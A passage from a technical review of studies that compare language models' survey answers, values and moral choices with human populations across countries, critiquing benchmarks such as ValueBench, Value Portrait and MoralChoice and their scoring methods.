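Durmus and colleagues found their Western pattern in one model from 2023. Liu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions. The models wrote out percentages, which the researchers compared with the answers in each of the 66 countries and regions using OpinionQA's alignment score. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. China was among the six countries it matched worst.

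Slovakia and Mongolia were also near the top, so "Western" does not describe the ranking exactly. One reason is that some publics are easier to match than others. Liu and colleagues therefore used the average distribution across all the countries as a baseline and calculated how well it matched each country. Chileans were close to the world average, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them less well than that average did. It matched the United States about as well as the average did and several other developed countries better, but it matched most countries worse than the average did, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. After this correction, Chile and Mongolia are no longer among the countries the model matches best, and the pattern looks more Western than it does in the raw scores.

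Since these models were writing percentages, the result shows which people those percentages describe when the prompt names no country. Wightman and colleagues measured models' own answers by giving 47 questions from the European Social Survey of 2023–24 to ten commercial models or settings, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium 3.5. They asked each model every question 20 times without mentioning any country, then compared its most frequent answer with the individual answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. To score each question, they divided the gap between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from one.

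The models agreed most with people in Scandinavia and central Europe and least with people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Averaged over the ten models, the difference in agreement between Sweden, the highest, and Bulgaria, the lowest, was 0.090. This is the best evidence for a Western lean in current models, because it uses recent answers and a survey that compares countries relatively well. It also shows that "the West" is too coarse a category, since Bulgaria is in the European Union and came last.

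The overall scores, from 0.581 to 0.745, are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which scored highest on the questions that every model answered, also tend to choose the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions, because at least one model always refused to answer them. Models and publics may well differ most on such questions.

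High scores outside the West don't refute the Western pattern. *Mind the Gap* compared models with weighted Pew surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had alignment scores of about 0.95 on questions that didn't mention religion. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.69 with the American public on OpinionQA, but OpinionQA uses different questions, and *Mind the Gap* includes no Western country for comparison.

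On questions that mentioned religion, the two models' scores fell to about 0.90, and *Mind the Gap* concludes that models represent religious views worst. Its breakdown by subject supports the weaker claim that both models did clearly worse on religion than on politics and government. Religion was not the worst subject for either model. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.902 on religion and 0.888 on questions about matters such as age, gender and education. Gemini scored 0.899 on religion and 0.895 on a mixed group of other questions.

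### Whether a model favours the country that built it

DeepSeek-R1 did not resemble the Chinese, although one might expect Chinese models to do so if training data and developers' attitudes explain the Western lean. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether models resemble the people of their home country, using small models from three countries: Gemma from the US, Bielik from Poland and Qwen from China. They described 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model 100 times per group how important God is in the life of a person from that group, from 1 to 10. Poland did not take part in Wave 7, so they used Slovakia instead. The table gives the average rescaled Wasserstein distances, where lower is better.

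| Model | Chinese groups | Slovak groups | American groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the models did best on its home country, and Qwen did worst on Chinese respondents. Over half of the Chinese respondents rated the importance of God in their lives as 1 out of 10, while Qwen usually answered 7 or 8, even for Chinese groups.

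This result is striking, but it concerns only one question, and Qwen, with 4 billion parameters, was much smaller than the other two models, which had 11 and 12 billion. Bielik's and Gemma's low distances for China also don't show that they understand the country especially well. Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that answers concentrated at one end of the scale are easier for a model to match than the widely spread answers of Slovaks and Americans. The experiment refutes the assumption that a model must favour its home country, but it doesn't establish which countries Chinese models favour in general.

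### Steering with the country's language

Durmus and colleagues found that translation did not bring a model to the speakers' opinions, whereas Liu and colleagues call it an effective form of steering. They tested eight languages in ten countries where the World Values Survey had used a single language, and took the questions from the survey's official translations. Switching from English to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. These are the average alignment scores of the eight models for two of the countries:

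| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Pretend to be from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five real examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Prompting in the local language alone helped about as much as naming the country in English, and combining the two helped more. The gains were modest, and not every model improved. GPT-5's score for Germany, for example, was 0.883 in English and 0.880 in German when the prompt named no country.

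The two studies disagree less than it seems because they tested different things. Durmus and colleagues tested whether a model prompted in Russian answers most like Russians, while Liu and colleagues tested whether its answers move closer to theirs. A gain of 0.02 can easily pass the second test and fail the first, since DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt differ by 0.11. The studies also used different models and different ways of obtaining the distribution of answers, so the effect of prompt language may also differ.

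Other evidence on language is mixed. In *Mind the Gap*, asking Gemma 3 questions about religion in Sinhala instead of English reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its answers and those of Sri Lankans from 0.47 to 0.32. But the Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47, although the two measures usually move together and both ignore the order of the answer options. According to the paper's results section, local languages consistently helped, but according to its discussion, the gaps persist and sometimes grow. Libovický also found only weak and inconsistent effects.

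Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked whether models that are better at a language also represent its speakers better. They had models write the replies that ten random people might give on a subject, rather than answer survey questions. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and never named a country. Another model classified each reply as for or against, and they correlated the shares in favour with the results of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

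Among three sizes of Google's Gemma, models with better language skills had a better cultural match in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, this relationship was clearly positive only in English, and it was negative in Dutch. Five of the six models were closer to Americans than to the Dutch when writing in Dutch, and three were closer to Americans than to Danes when writing in Danish. In Portuguese, none was closer to Americans than to Portuguese speakers. The highest correlations between a model and any population were about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated at 0.7 to 0.95.

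A model's consistency predicted its cultural match better than its language skills did. A consistent model gives similar shares of answers in favour each time it is asked about the same subject. The finding is partly statistical, because answers that change at random between attempts can't correlate strongly with any country's answers, however accurate the model's information about that country is. More attempts per subject would help to distinguish noisy models from those that lack cultural knowledge.

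### How much the country's name contributes

When steering works, the model might be combining the country with the other details it has about a person, or just applying the country's reputation. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tried to separate these explanations. Wang gave two small open models the profiles of 685 European Social Survey respondents from each of 30 countries and asked the models for the respondents' answers to 42 questions. For each question, Wang correlated the countries' average simulated answers with their average real answers.

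When the profile contained only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03, so the simulation was useless for ranking countries. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding further traits, such as education, income or political views, brought no consistent gain. Wang concludes that naming the country leads the model to apply a single expectation about it, whatever the person's other traits. This fits the Russian example, in which the model gave all Russians the same conservative morals, although their views are divided.

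Wang also predicted each country's average from those of its neighbours, without a language model. This was more accurate than every version of the simulation and ranked the countries about as well, so the correlation of 0.52 is less useful than it may sound. The method requires survey data from the neighbours, which exist for most of Europe. The models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones might beat this baseline. A study that claims to simulate countries should at least report this baseline.

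Some of the errors came from the answer format. Most prompts gave the scale only as numbers, such as 1 to 5, without saying which end meant agreement. On some questions where a lower number meant more of the attitude, the model ranked the countries in reverse order. Labeling both ends of the scale in words fixed this problem. A researcher who saw only the original results could easily have attributed these errors to the model's ignorance of Europe.

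### What a national average hides

A model that matches a country's average answers may still agree more with some groups in that country than with others. Wightman and colleagues examined how agreement with their ten models varied across 15 traits of the respondents. Agreement was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. It was 0.039 higher for people who live comfortably on their income than for those who find it very difficult to do so. The largest gap was by religion, with agreement 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Religious people in general agreed less with the models than non-religious people did. This may be partly because some of the questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most of the models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

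These gaps are smaller than the one between Sweden and Bulgaria. However, ranking countries by their averages doesn't show how much people vary within each country. Country of residence explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how closely individuals agreed with a model, so at least 72% of the variation was among people living in the same country. The 15 traits explained about as much as country or less, and country and traits together explained 28% to 43%.

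Sweden's larger share of graduates and smaller share of religious people don't fully explain why Swedes agree with the models. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of the 15 traits, the differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages went from 0.032 to 0.029. It is unclear from this analysis whether the rest of the Swedish result comes from politics, the media, history or a way of using answer scales.

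The results depend on the choice of questions. On the 21 questions that measure personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or success, country explained far less of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium. National differences therefore come largely from opinions on public matters, where people in a country share a government and a press. A study that uses questions about public matters will tend to find that models differ from countries, while one that uses questions about personal values may find that models differ from social groups.

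Reducing a model's average error for some groups can also shift the error to others. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik on the answers of the five American groups it had matched worst, leaving out all questions about religion, and then tested it again on the importance of God. Its distance from the five groups fell by 17% on average, a real success on a subject left out of the fine-tuning. But the groups it then matched worst were all made up of elderly Chinese people, and none had been among the worst before, a change that an overall average would only partly show.

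### Scoring individuals

Some newer benchmarks check a model's prediction for each respondent, which comparing national averages can't do. If half of a country agrees with a statement, a simulation can reproduce the 50% exactly and still assign every person the wrong answer. Wang found that, whatever the prompt, the models could tell almost nothing about which people within a country held which attitude, even in countries whose averages they predicted well.

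*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks about a different subject each year. The full dataset has 481,629 respondents from more than 30 countries, and the main tests used 5,000 of them. Each model received a respondent's age, education, religion and other traits, and had to choose the exact answer that person gave. Accuracy was usually between 30% and 40%, compared with 22% for random guessing. GPT-4o reached 38.5%. Letting two Qwen models reason before answering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

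Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If 40% of people choose the most common answer to a question, a program that always gives that answer is right 40% of the time with no information about the individual. *SocioBench* doesn't compare the models with this stronger baseline, so we can't tell from its results whether they used the respondents' traits. Accuracy also counts near misses as wrong. The models were less accurate for Africans than for Europeans, North Americans and people from Oceania, as one would expect from the country comparisons. However, the main sample has only about 500 people for each topic, or roughly 15 to 20 per country, which is too few to rank countries.

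*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scores models on their predictions for both individuals and groups, so it can show whether the two improve together. In one of its four tasks, a model reads a person's profile and predicts whether that person's attitude on a topic is positive, neutral or negative. General models got between 28% and 45% right, compared with about 33% for guessing. After training on interviews and survey data, three small models got between 55% and 57% right.

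Before the training, giving the same three models a few examples in the prompt reduced the Wasserstein distance to the groups' attitudes from over 1.5 to between 0.30 and 0.45. The training then raised individual accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points but barely changed the group distance, which increased slightly for two of the models. Comparing only group distributions would therefore have missed the improvement in individual accuracy.

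Predicting an individual's answers may require information that no list of traits contains. Wang cites a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who gave models participants' interviews or survey answers. The models reproduced the participants' answers 82% to 86% as consistently as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later.

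## ValueBench: psychological questionnaires

Psychological questionnaires are designed to score individuals, not to describe populations. ValueBench uses dozens of them to find out which values a language model's advice favours. The scores are easy to compare between models, but ValueBench includes no human answers to compare them with.

### How a questionnaire scores a person

A psychometric inventory consists of short statements, called items, and a rating scale. The values questionnaire in the European Social Survey has 21 items, each describing a person, such as someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. GESIS, a German social-science institute, recommends numbering the answers so that 6 means "very much like me". The score for each value is the average of the answers to its two or three items.

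Some people rate nearly everything highly, so researchers often centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating over all the items. For example, if two people both average 3 on the items about power, but one averages 4.5 over the whole questionnaire and the other averages 3, their centred scores for power are −1.5 and 0. The first person values power much less than their other values.

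Some inventories contain reverse-scored items, which express the opposite of the trait. A tidiness questionnaire might include "I often leave my things lying around". If items are rated from 1 to 6, the researcher subtracts the rating for this item from 7, so someone who agrees with everything gets a middling score instead of a high one. Not every inventory has such items, and researchers who use the University of Texas at Austin's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* simply average the ratings.

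Many inventories divide a broad trait into subscales. HEXACO, a personality inventory, treats sociability, liveliness, social boldness and social self-esteem as parts of extraversion.

A score means little without population norms, which show how a reference population scores. In 2012, 54,673 people in 29 countries gave the item about money an average rating of 3.10, with a standard deviation of 1.40. The German average was 2.70, with a standard deviation of 1.28. Someone who answers 4 is therefore about 0.6 standard deviations above the average for all 29 countries and about 1 standard deviation above the German average.

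### Schwartz's theory of basic values

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives values from three universal requirements: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the survival of their groups. The original theory has ten values in four categories.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
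| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) | Self-enhancement |

Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. The ten values form a circle, in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. A person can often pursue power and achievement through the same action, such as winning a promotion, but can seldom pursue power and universalism that way. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

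The circle implies a testable pattern in how other variables correlate with the values. Religiosity, for instance, usually has its strongest positive relationship with tradition, and the relationship weakens in both directions around the circle until it reaches hedonism. Correlations between the values themselves also show the pattern. Among Germans in 2012, GESIS estimated a correlation of 0.81 between stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbours, and −0.36 between stimulation and tradition. The correlation between power and achievement was 0.98, so the short questionnaire barely separates those two.

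Items meant to measure the same value agree more closely in longer questionnaires. On a common measure of this agreement, where 1 is perfect, Schwartz reports an average of 0.57 for the 21-item version and 0.77 for the newest version, which has 57 items.

Comparing countries is harder. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers who tested the 21-item version across countries could separate only seven values. Even for those seven, a difference between two countries' averages may not be meaningful. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* notes that researchers have validated the theory in over 80 countries but that results from Chinese samples are inconsistent.

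### From a statement to a request for advice

Ren and colleagues collected 453 value dimensions from 44 inventories, including Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. They use "value" so broadly that the list includes talkativeness, anxiety and proneness to fantasy, and they acknowledge that some dimensions have little to do with values. Nine of the inventories they list give only names or definitions of values, with no statements to test, so the main test covers fewer than 453 dimensions.

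Earlier studies asked models to rate their agreement with the original statements. Ren and colleagues object that users rarely ask such questions, that tuned models often refuse to answer them, and that a model's ratings can contradict its advice. They therefore turn each statement into a question that a confused person might ask.

For example, the statement "I dislike unpredictable situations" expresses a preference for predictability. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrites it as "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?", and the model under test answers in at most 50 words. GPT-4 Turbo then reads the question and the reply, writes a short explanation, and rates the reply from 0 for "no" to 10 for "yes". It might give a 3 to a reply saying that the dislike is natural but that learning to adapt is worthwhile.

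If the inventory also contains a reversed statement, such as one about enjoying surprises, a rating of 8 is scored as 10 − 8 = 2. The model's score for preference for predictability is the average over all the items for that value. With these two items, it would be 2.5.

Rewriting the statement as a question changes what the item measures, from how the respondent feels to how they think someone ought to feel. Many people dislike unpredictable situations but would still advise a friend to get used to them. Psychologists validated the original statements on people, and Ren and colleagues accept that their rewriting and automatic rating may introduce noise and bias.

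### What the six models advised

These are the models' scores on the ten values in Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire:

| Value | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Self-direction | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Benevolence | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
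| Security | 9.0 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Hedonism | 8.0 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Conformity | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Tradition | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Stimulation | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Achievement | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Power | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The six models, all now several generations old, strongly encouraged universalism, self-direction and benevolence and discouraged power. Ren and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during training shared these preferences. The models differed more on hedonism and on the belief that one person's gain is another's loss, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1 and the others between 2.8 and 4.0.

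Ren and colleagues report that related inventories give consistent results, but this is true only of some. Two inventories of the need for firm answers produced similar profiles despite having different items. Others gave different results for values with the same name. On one inventory, no model scored above 3.0 for uncertainty avoidance, while on another none scored below 4.3. Achievement scores were around 5 on Schwartz's questionnaire and nearly 10 on the Life Values Inventory. Schwartz's items describe people who want others to admire or recognise their success, and a model might well discourage that desire while praising hard work. Anyone claiming that a model "values achievement" therefore needs to specify the inventory.

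### How reliable the automatic rater is

To check GPT-4 Turbo's ratings, Ren and colleagues randomly picked 100 pairs of replies to the same question, leaving out pairs with equal ratings. A master's student in sociology judged which reply in each pair leaned more towards "yes", and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 80% of the pairs.

Guessing would give about 50%, so the rater clearly does better than chance. However, with 100 pairs the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and one student's judgement is a weak standard. The check also covers only the order of the ratings. If GPT-4 Turbo rated every reply two points too high, it would still put each pair in the right order, but every average would be two points too high. Such an error would seriously distort comparisons between models and people, though it would matter little for ranking models.

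### Testing whether models understand values

ValueBench also tests what models know about values. In one test, the model reads two values and decides whether they are related, meaning that one is part of the other or that they are synonyms or opposites. GPT-4 Turbo found 88.7% of the related pairs, and 82.9% of the pairs it called related really were. When the prompt listed "A is part of B" and "B is part of A" as separate possibilities, those figures fell to 67.5% and 64.0%, although the task was logically the same.

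In another test, models read a statement and named the three values most relevant to it. At least one of the three matched the inventory's label for 79% to 85% of the statements, as judged again by GPT-4 Turbo. Models also wrote arguments for or against a given value. These were nearly always on topic (8.6 to 9.4 out of 10) but added little to the definition the models had been given (4.2 to 5.5).

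Good results on these tests show that a model knows the psychologists' categories, not which values it favours.

### What a comparison with people would need

ValueBench's main test gives one fixed score per model and value, with no distribution of answers to the same question, because Ren and colleagues always take the model's most probable reply. It also lacks human answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.0 for power and Llama-2 70B scored 1.3, but ValueBench can't show which is closer to any population. The models' low scores for power may be typical of people too, since Europeans in 2012 rated the item about wealth 3.10 and the one about treating everyone equally 4.97.

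Published norms for Schwartz's questionnaires don't solve the problem because they measure something different. People answering those questionnaires rate how similar they feel to a described person on a scale from 1 to 6, whereas ValueBench scores how strongly a reply recommends something on a scale from 0 to 10. Rescaling the scores would make the numbers look comparable, but the questions would still be different.

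A fair comparison would need norms from a weighted survey sample of a defined population. Respondents would have to answer the same questions as the models, for example by advising a friend in 50 words on whether to dislike unpredictable situations. GPT-4 Turbo would then have to rate their replies with the same instructions, and human judges would have to check that it doesn't rate people differently because their writing is blunter or less tidy. The researchers would also need to sample each model's replies repeatedly, so that they could measure the distance between the model's distribution of ratings and the population's.

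A cheaper option is to give models the original statements and compare their answers with the existing human norms. The wording then matches, but the test no longer uses realistic requests for advice, which were the reason for building ValueBench.

### Value Portrait: items tied to people's measured values

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) keep realistic requests but use people to establish which values a reply expresses. They first checked two older datasets in which annotators or models had labelled texts with values. If a label is right, people who hold that value should find the text closer to their own thoughts than other people do. They did so for only 5% of the sampled items in one dataset and 10% in the other.

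For their own benchmark, Han and colleagues took 104 questions from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each question, 520 in total. The researchers then asked 681 people how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. The same people completed Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. If those who scored high on benevolence tended to agree with a reply, and those who scored low did not, the reply became an item for benevolence.

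Han and colleagues tested 5,200 pairs of replies and values and found 549 links, which they defined as correlations stronger than 0.3 in either direction. With 46 people per reply, chance alone would produce about 220 correlations that large. A substantial minority of the links may therefore be false, and a second group of raters would help identify which ones.

Models rate the same replies on the same six-point scale, and Han and colleagues centre the scores. Most of the 44 models they tested put benevolence, security and self-direction first and gave low priority to power, achievement and tradition. These results broadly agree with ValueBench's, although its models were fairly favourable to tradition.

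Han and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's portrayal of demographic groups with the answers of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. GPT-4o scored 0.58 higher on tradition when it answered as a man than when it answered as a woman, whereas women in the survey scored 0.11 higher than men. GPT-4o also portrayed people on the left as more hedonistic than people on the right by 0.74, while the difference in the survey was 0.03.

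In these comparisons, GPT-4o and the Europeans still answered different questions, because GPT-4o rated replies while the Europeans rated Schwartz's descriptions of people. This could explain some of the difference in size, but is less likely to explain the reversal on tradition. Using the 681 raters' own answers would make the wording identical, but the raters were English-speaking volunteers from an online platform, and there were only about 46 answers per reply.

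### Whether models reproduce the circle of values

Schwartz's theory also makes it possible to compare how values correlate with each other, rather than how high each one scores. Like Libovický's self-correlation distance, this comparison can show that a population is implausible even when its average scores are plausible.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to six models, 300 times for each prompt and temperature. The human answers came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, though the sample was not representative. For both the models and the people, Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlations between the 19 values and mapped the values so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. They then rotated each model's map to fit the human one and added up the squared distances between matching points.

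The prompts differed in how they described the person answering. A "value anchor" prompt described someone with one value, such as obeying all rules and laws.

| What the prompt added | Misfit with the human map (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| A name and title | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| A short character sketch written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
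| A value anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

When the prompt had no added information, the models' answers varied little. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for close others 18th, while people ranked them 16th and first. With the value anchor, every model's map resembled the human circle. The models scored the value in the prompt highest, and for nearly all of them, scores fell steadily for values farther from it around the circle.

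Rozen and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit understanding of how human values fit together. The evidence supports this, but it concerns the models' knowledge rather than their own values. The researchers made the simulated people differ by assigning each one a value from the theory they were testing, so a model that had learned Schwartz's circle from textbooks would also do well.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) asked how to combine such simulated people into a population. They prompted seven models to hold each of the ten values in turn and gave them the 40-item questionnaire. When equal numbers of simulated people held each value, similarity to the human map averaged 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Earlier research suggested that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. The average rose to 0.83 when the researchers represented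 this group with answers from models that weren't prompted to hold a value, and weighted the ten values by how common they are among people.

They also tested whether the models' values predicted their behaviour as people's values do. The correlations between values and behaviour matched the human pattern well for choices in a charity game (0.78 on average) but only moderately for everyday helpfulness (0.39), where one small model showed no match.

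High similarity on such tests doesn't mean that a simulated population has realistic opinions, because correlations don't depend on averages or spread. If every simulated person were twice as far from the average on every value as a real person, the map would look the same. These tests therefore can't detect the exaggerated group differences that Han and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

### Making people and models rank the same statements

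On a rating scale, a model can give nearly everything a high score, as the many scores of 10 on ValueBench show. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren et al., 2026) prevents this by making both people and models prioritize. In its version of a Q-sort, 35 people placed 140 moral statements in nine columns, from −4 to +4. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight at each end. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, ten times at each of two temperatures, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same columns.

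The people's rankings fell into three broad viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. They then compared the relationships between statements in these viewpoints with those in each model's ten rankings. Agreement was weak. On one measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship, the highest score was 0.37, for GPT-5.1. On another measure, the highest score was 0.18, for DeepSeek-V3.

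The human structure comes from disagreements between people, while a model's structure comes from variation between repeated runs of the same model, so there is no strong reason to expect the two to look alike. Two Qwen models produced identical rankings on every run, which left no variation to analyse, so they received no score.

A simpler check avoids this problem by correlating each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it matches best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest 0.33, so the models' priorities differed considerably from those of the 35 people. But GPT-5.1's priorities changed nearly as much when Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt. The correlation between its old and new average rankings was only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. These figures are rough because each wording had only three runs, but a ranking that changes this much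 with the prompt is a poor basis for saying how far GPT-5.1's values are from people's.

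## Moral-choice datasets

A person who ranks honesty above everything else may still lie to protect a friend. Moral-choice datasets therefore use questions about which act is right in a particular situation, instead of questions about values in general. The human judgments used for comparison come from groups ranging from three annotators per scenario to samples that resemble a country's population, and this difference mostly determines what a dataset can show about a model.

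### MoralChoice

Scherrer and colleagues based MoralChoice on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". For the clear cases, they used GPT-4 to generate 1,142 scenarios, each with one good act and one that breaks a rule. They removed duplicates, showed each remaining scenario to three annotators, and kept the 687 in which a majority thought one act was clearly better. For the ambiguous cases, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand, used text-davinci-003 to generate more in the same style, and kept 680 of about 2,000. The total is 1,367 scenarios, although the paper's list of contributions gives 1,767.

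The 28 models, all tuned, answered each question in six forms. These combined three wordings with both orders of the two acts, because models can be sensitive to order. The models were asked to choose A or B in one wording, repeat the act they preferred in another, and compare the two acts in the third.

Since the models answer in words, many different replies can express the same choice. The action likelihood of an act $a$ in scenario $x$ is the total probability of all the replies that amount to choosing it:

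$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c(a)}p(s\mid x)$$

Here $c(a)$ is the set of those replies. Nobody can list them all, so Scherrer and colleagues sampled replies at a temperature of 1, five per question form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, and sorted them by fixed rules. They then averaged the action likelihood over the six forms $z$, which gives the marginal action likelihood:

$$\bar p(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z}p(a\mid z(x))$$

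An average of 0.5 can mean two very different things. One model may be torn whatever the wording, while another always chooses the first act in three of the forms and always the second act in the other three. Question-form consistency separates them. It is one minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each form's distribution $P_z$ to the average distribution $\bar P$:

$$1-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z}D(P_z\,\|\,\bar P)$$

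In this example, the torn model has a consistency of 1 and the other has a consistency of 0. The three smallest OpenAI models were uncertain on the clear cases largely because their answers, though confident, changed with the wording and the order of the options.

Most models chose the sensible act in the clear scenarios. The exceptions often involved games and sport. At least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball, deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck, or take a shortcut in a marathon.

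Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, typically split their answers about 80–20. The choices of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 were also closely correlated with one another, at 0.75 or higher. All four refused to help the terminally ill mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models similar leanings, though they did not test this.

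No sample of people answered the questions, so these results don't show whether the models disagree with the public. A model that refuses to assist in the suicide 80% of the time would match a public that splits 80–20 but not one that is evenly divided. MoralChoice can show only that a model has a clear preference in cases the researchers consider open.

Its measure of indecision does not distinguish a model that refuses to choose from one that finds both acts equally good, because the researchers record a likelihood of 0.5 whenever a model gives no valid answer to a question form. They reduced this problem by instructing the models not to refuse.

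More human judgements don't by themselves provide a distribution of answers. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), *Delphi*, an earlier model of moral judgement, learned from 1.75 million judgements, mostly from educated Americans. But such models are usually tested on whether they predict people's judgements correctly, which gives little information about how divided people are.

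### A small survey on the ambiguous cases

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. The newer models were much more decisive than those from 2023. For 19 of the 22, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking act was below 0.5, and for recent releases it was often below 0.25.

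They also surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios and sorted the scenarios into three classes by the share of people who would break the rule: over 60%, under 40%, or in between. They sorted the models' answers in the same way. GPT-4o-mini's answers fell into the same class as people's on 13 of the 20 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did on 10.

This is at least a comparison with people, but a rough one. Each scenario had four versions and each person saw only one, so each version got about 33 answers. If a population were split exactly evenly, a sample of that size would still fall outside the middle category about 30% of the time. Also, 86% of the respondents had a European background and 71% were under 35.

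The four versions tested what changes people's minds. In the first version of one scenario, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The second version adds that killing him could prevent further deaths, the third describes the hostages' screams, and in the fourth the hostages are the respondent's own family. People moved most towards breaking the rule when the victims were people close to them (by 12 percentage points) and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8 points). Most models responded most strongly to the benefits.

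A model that agreed with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily change its answers where people changed theirs. OpenHermes, a small model based on Mistral, matched people on only 7 of the 20 scenarios, but when the text stressed benefits or suffering, its answers shifted more like people's than GPT-4o-mini's did.

Some MoralChoice scenarios involve several rules at once, so a choice doesn't show which rule mattered. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) keeps only dilemmas in which one act breaks exactly one rule, and rewrites them so that somebody else has already acted. The resulting 60 scenarios are about killing, breaking the law and deceiving.

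### Verdicts from an advice forum

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the forum to build the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 dilemmas with 32 human judgements each, 51,776 in total. Each judgement consists of a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the commenter's reasons. The dataset keeps the full distribution of verdicts, whereas earlier work usually kept only the most popular one.

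The researchers asked each model for the same number of judgements as humans had given, then measured the difference between the model's and the humans' shares of "acceptable" judgements. With only two options, this difference equals the total variation distance.

| Respondent | Average gap, temperature 0 | Average gap, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models answering in turn | 0.29 | 0.22 |
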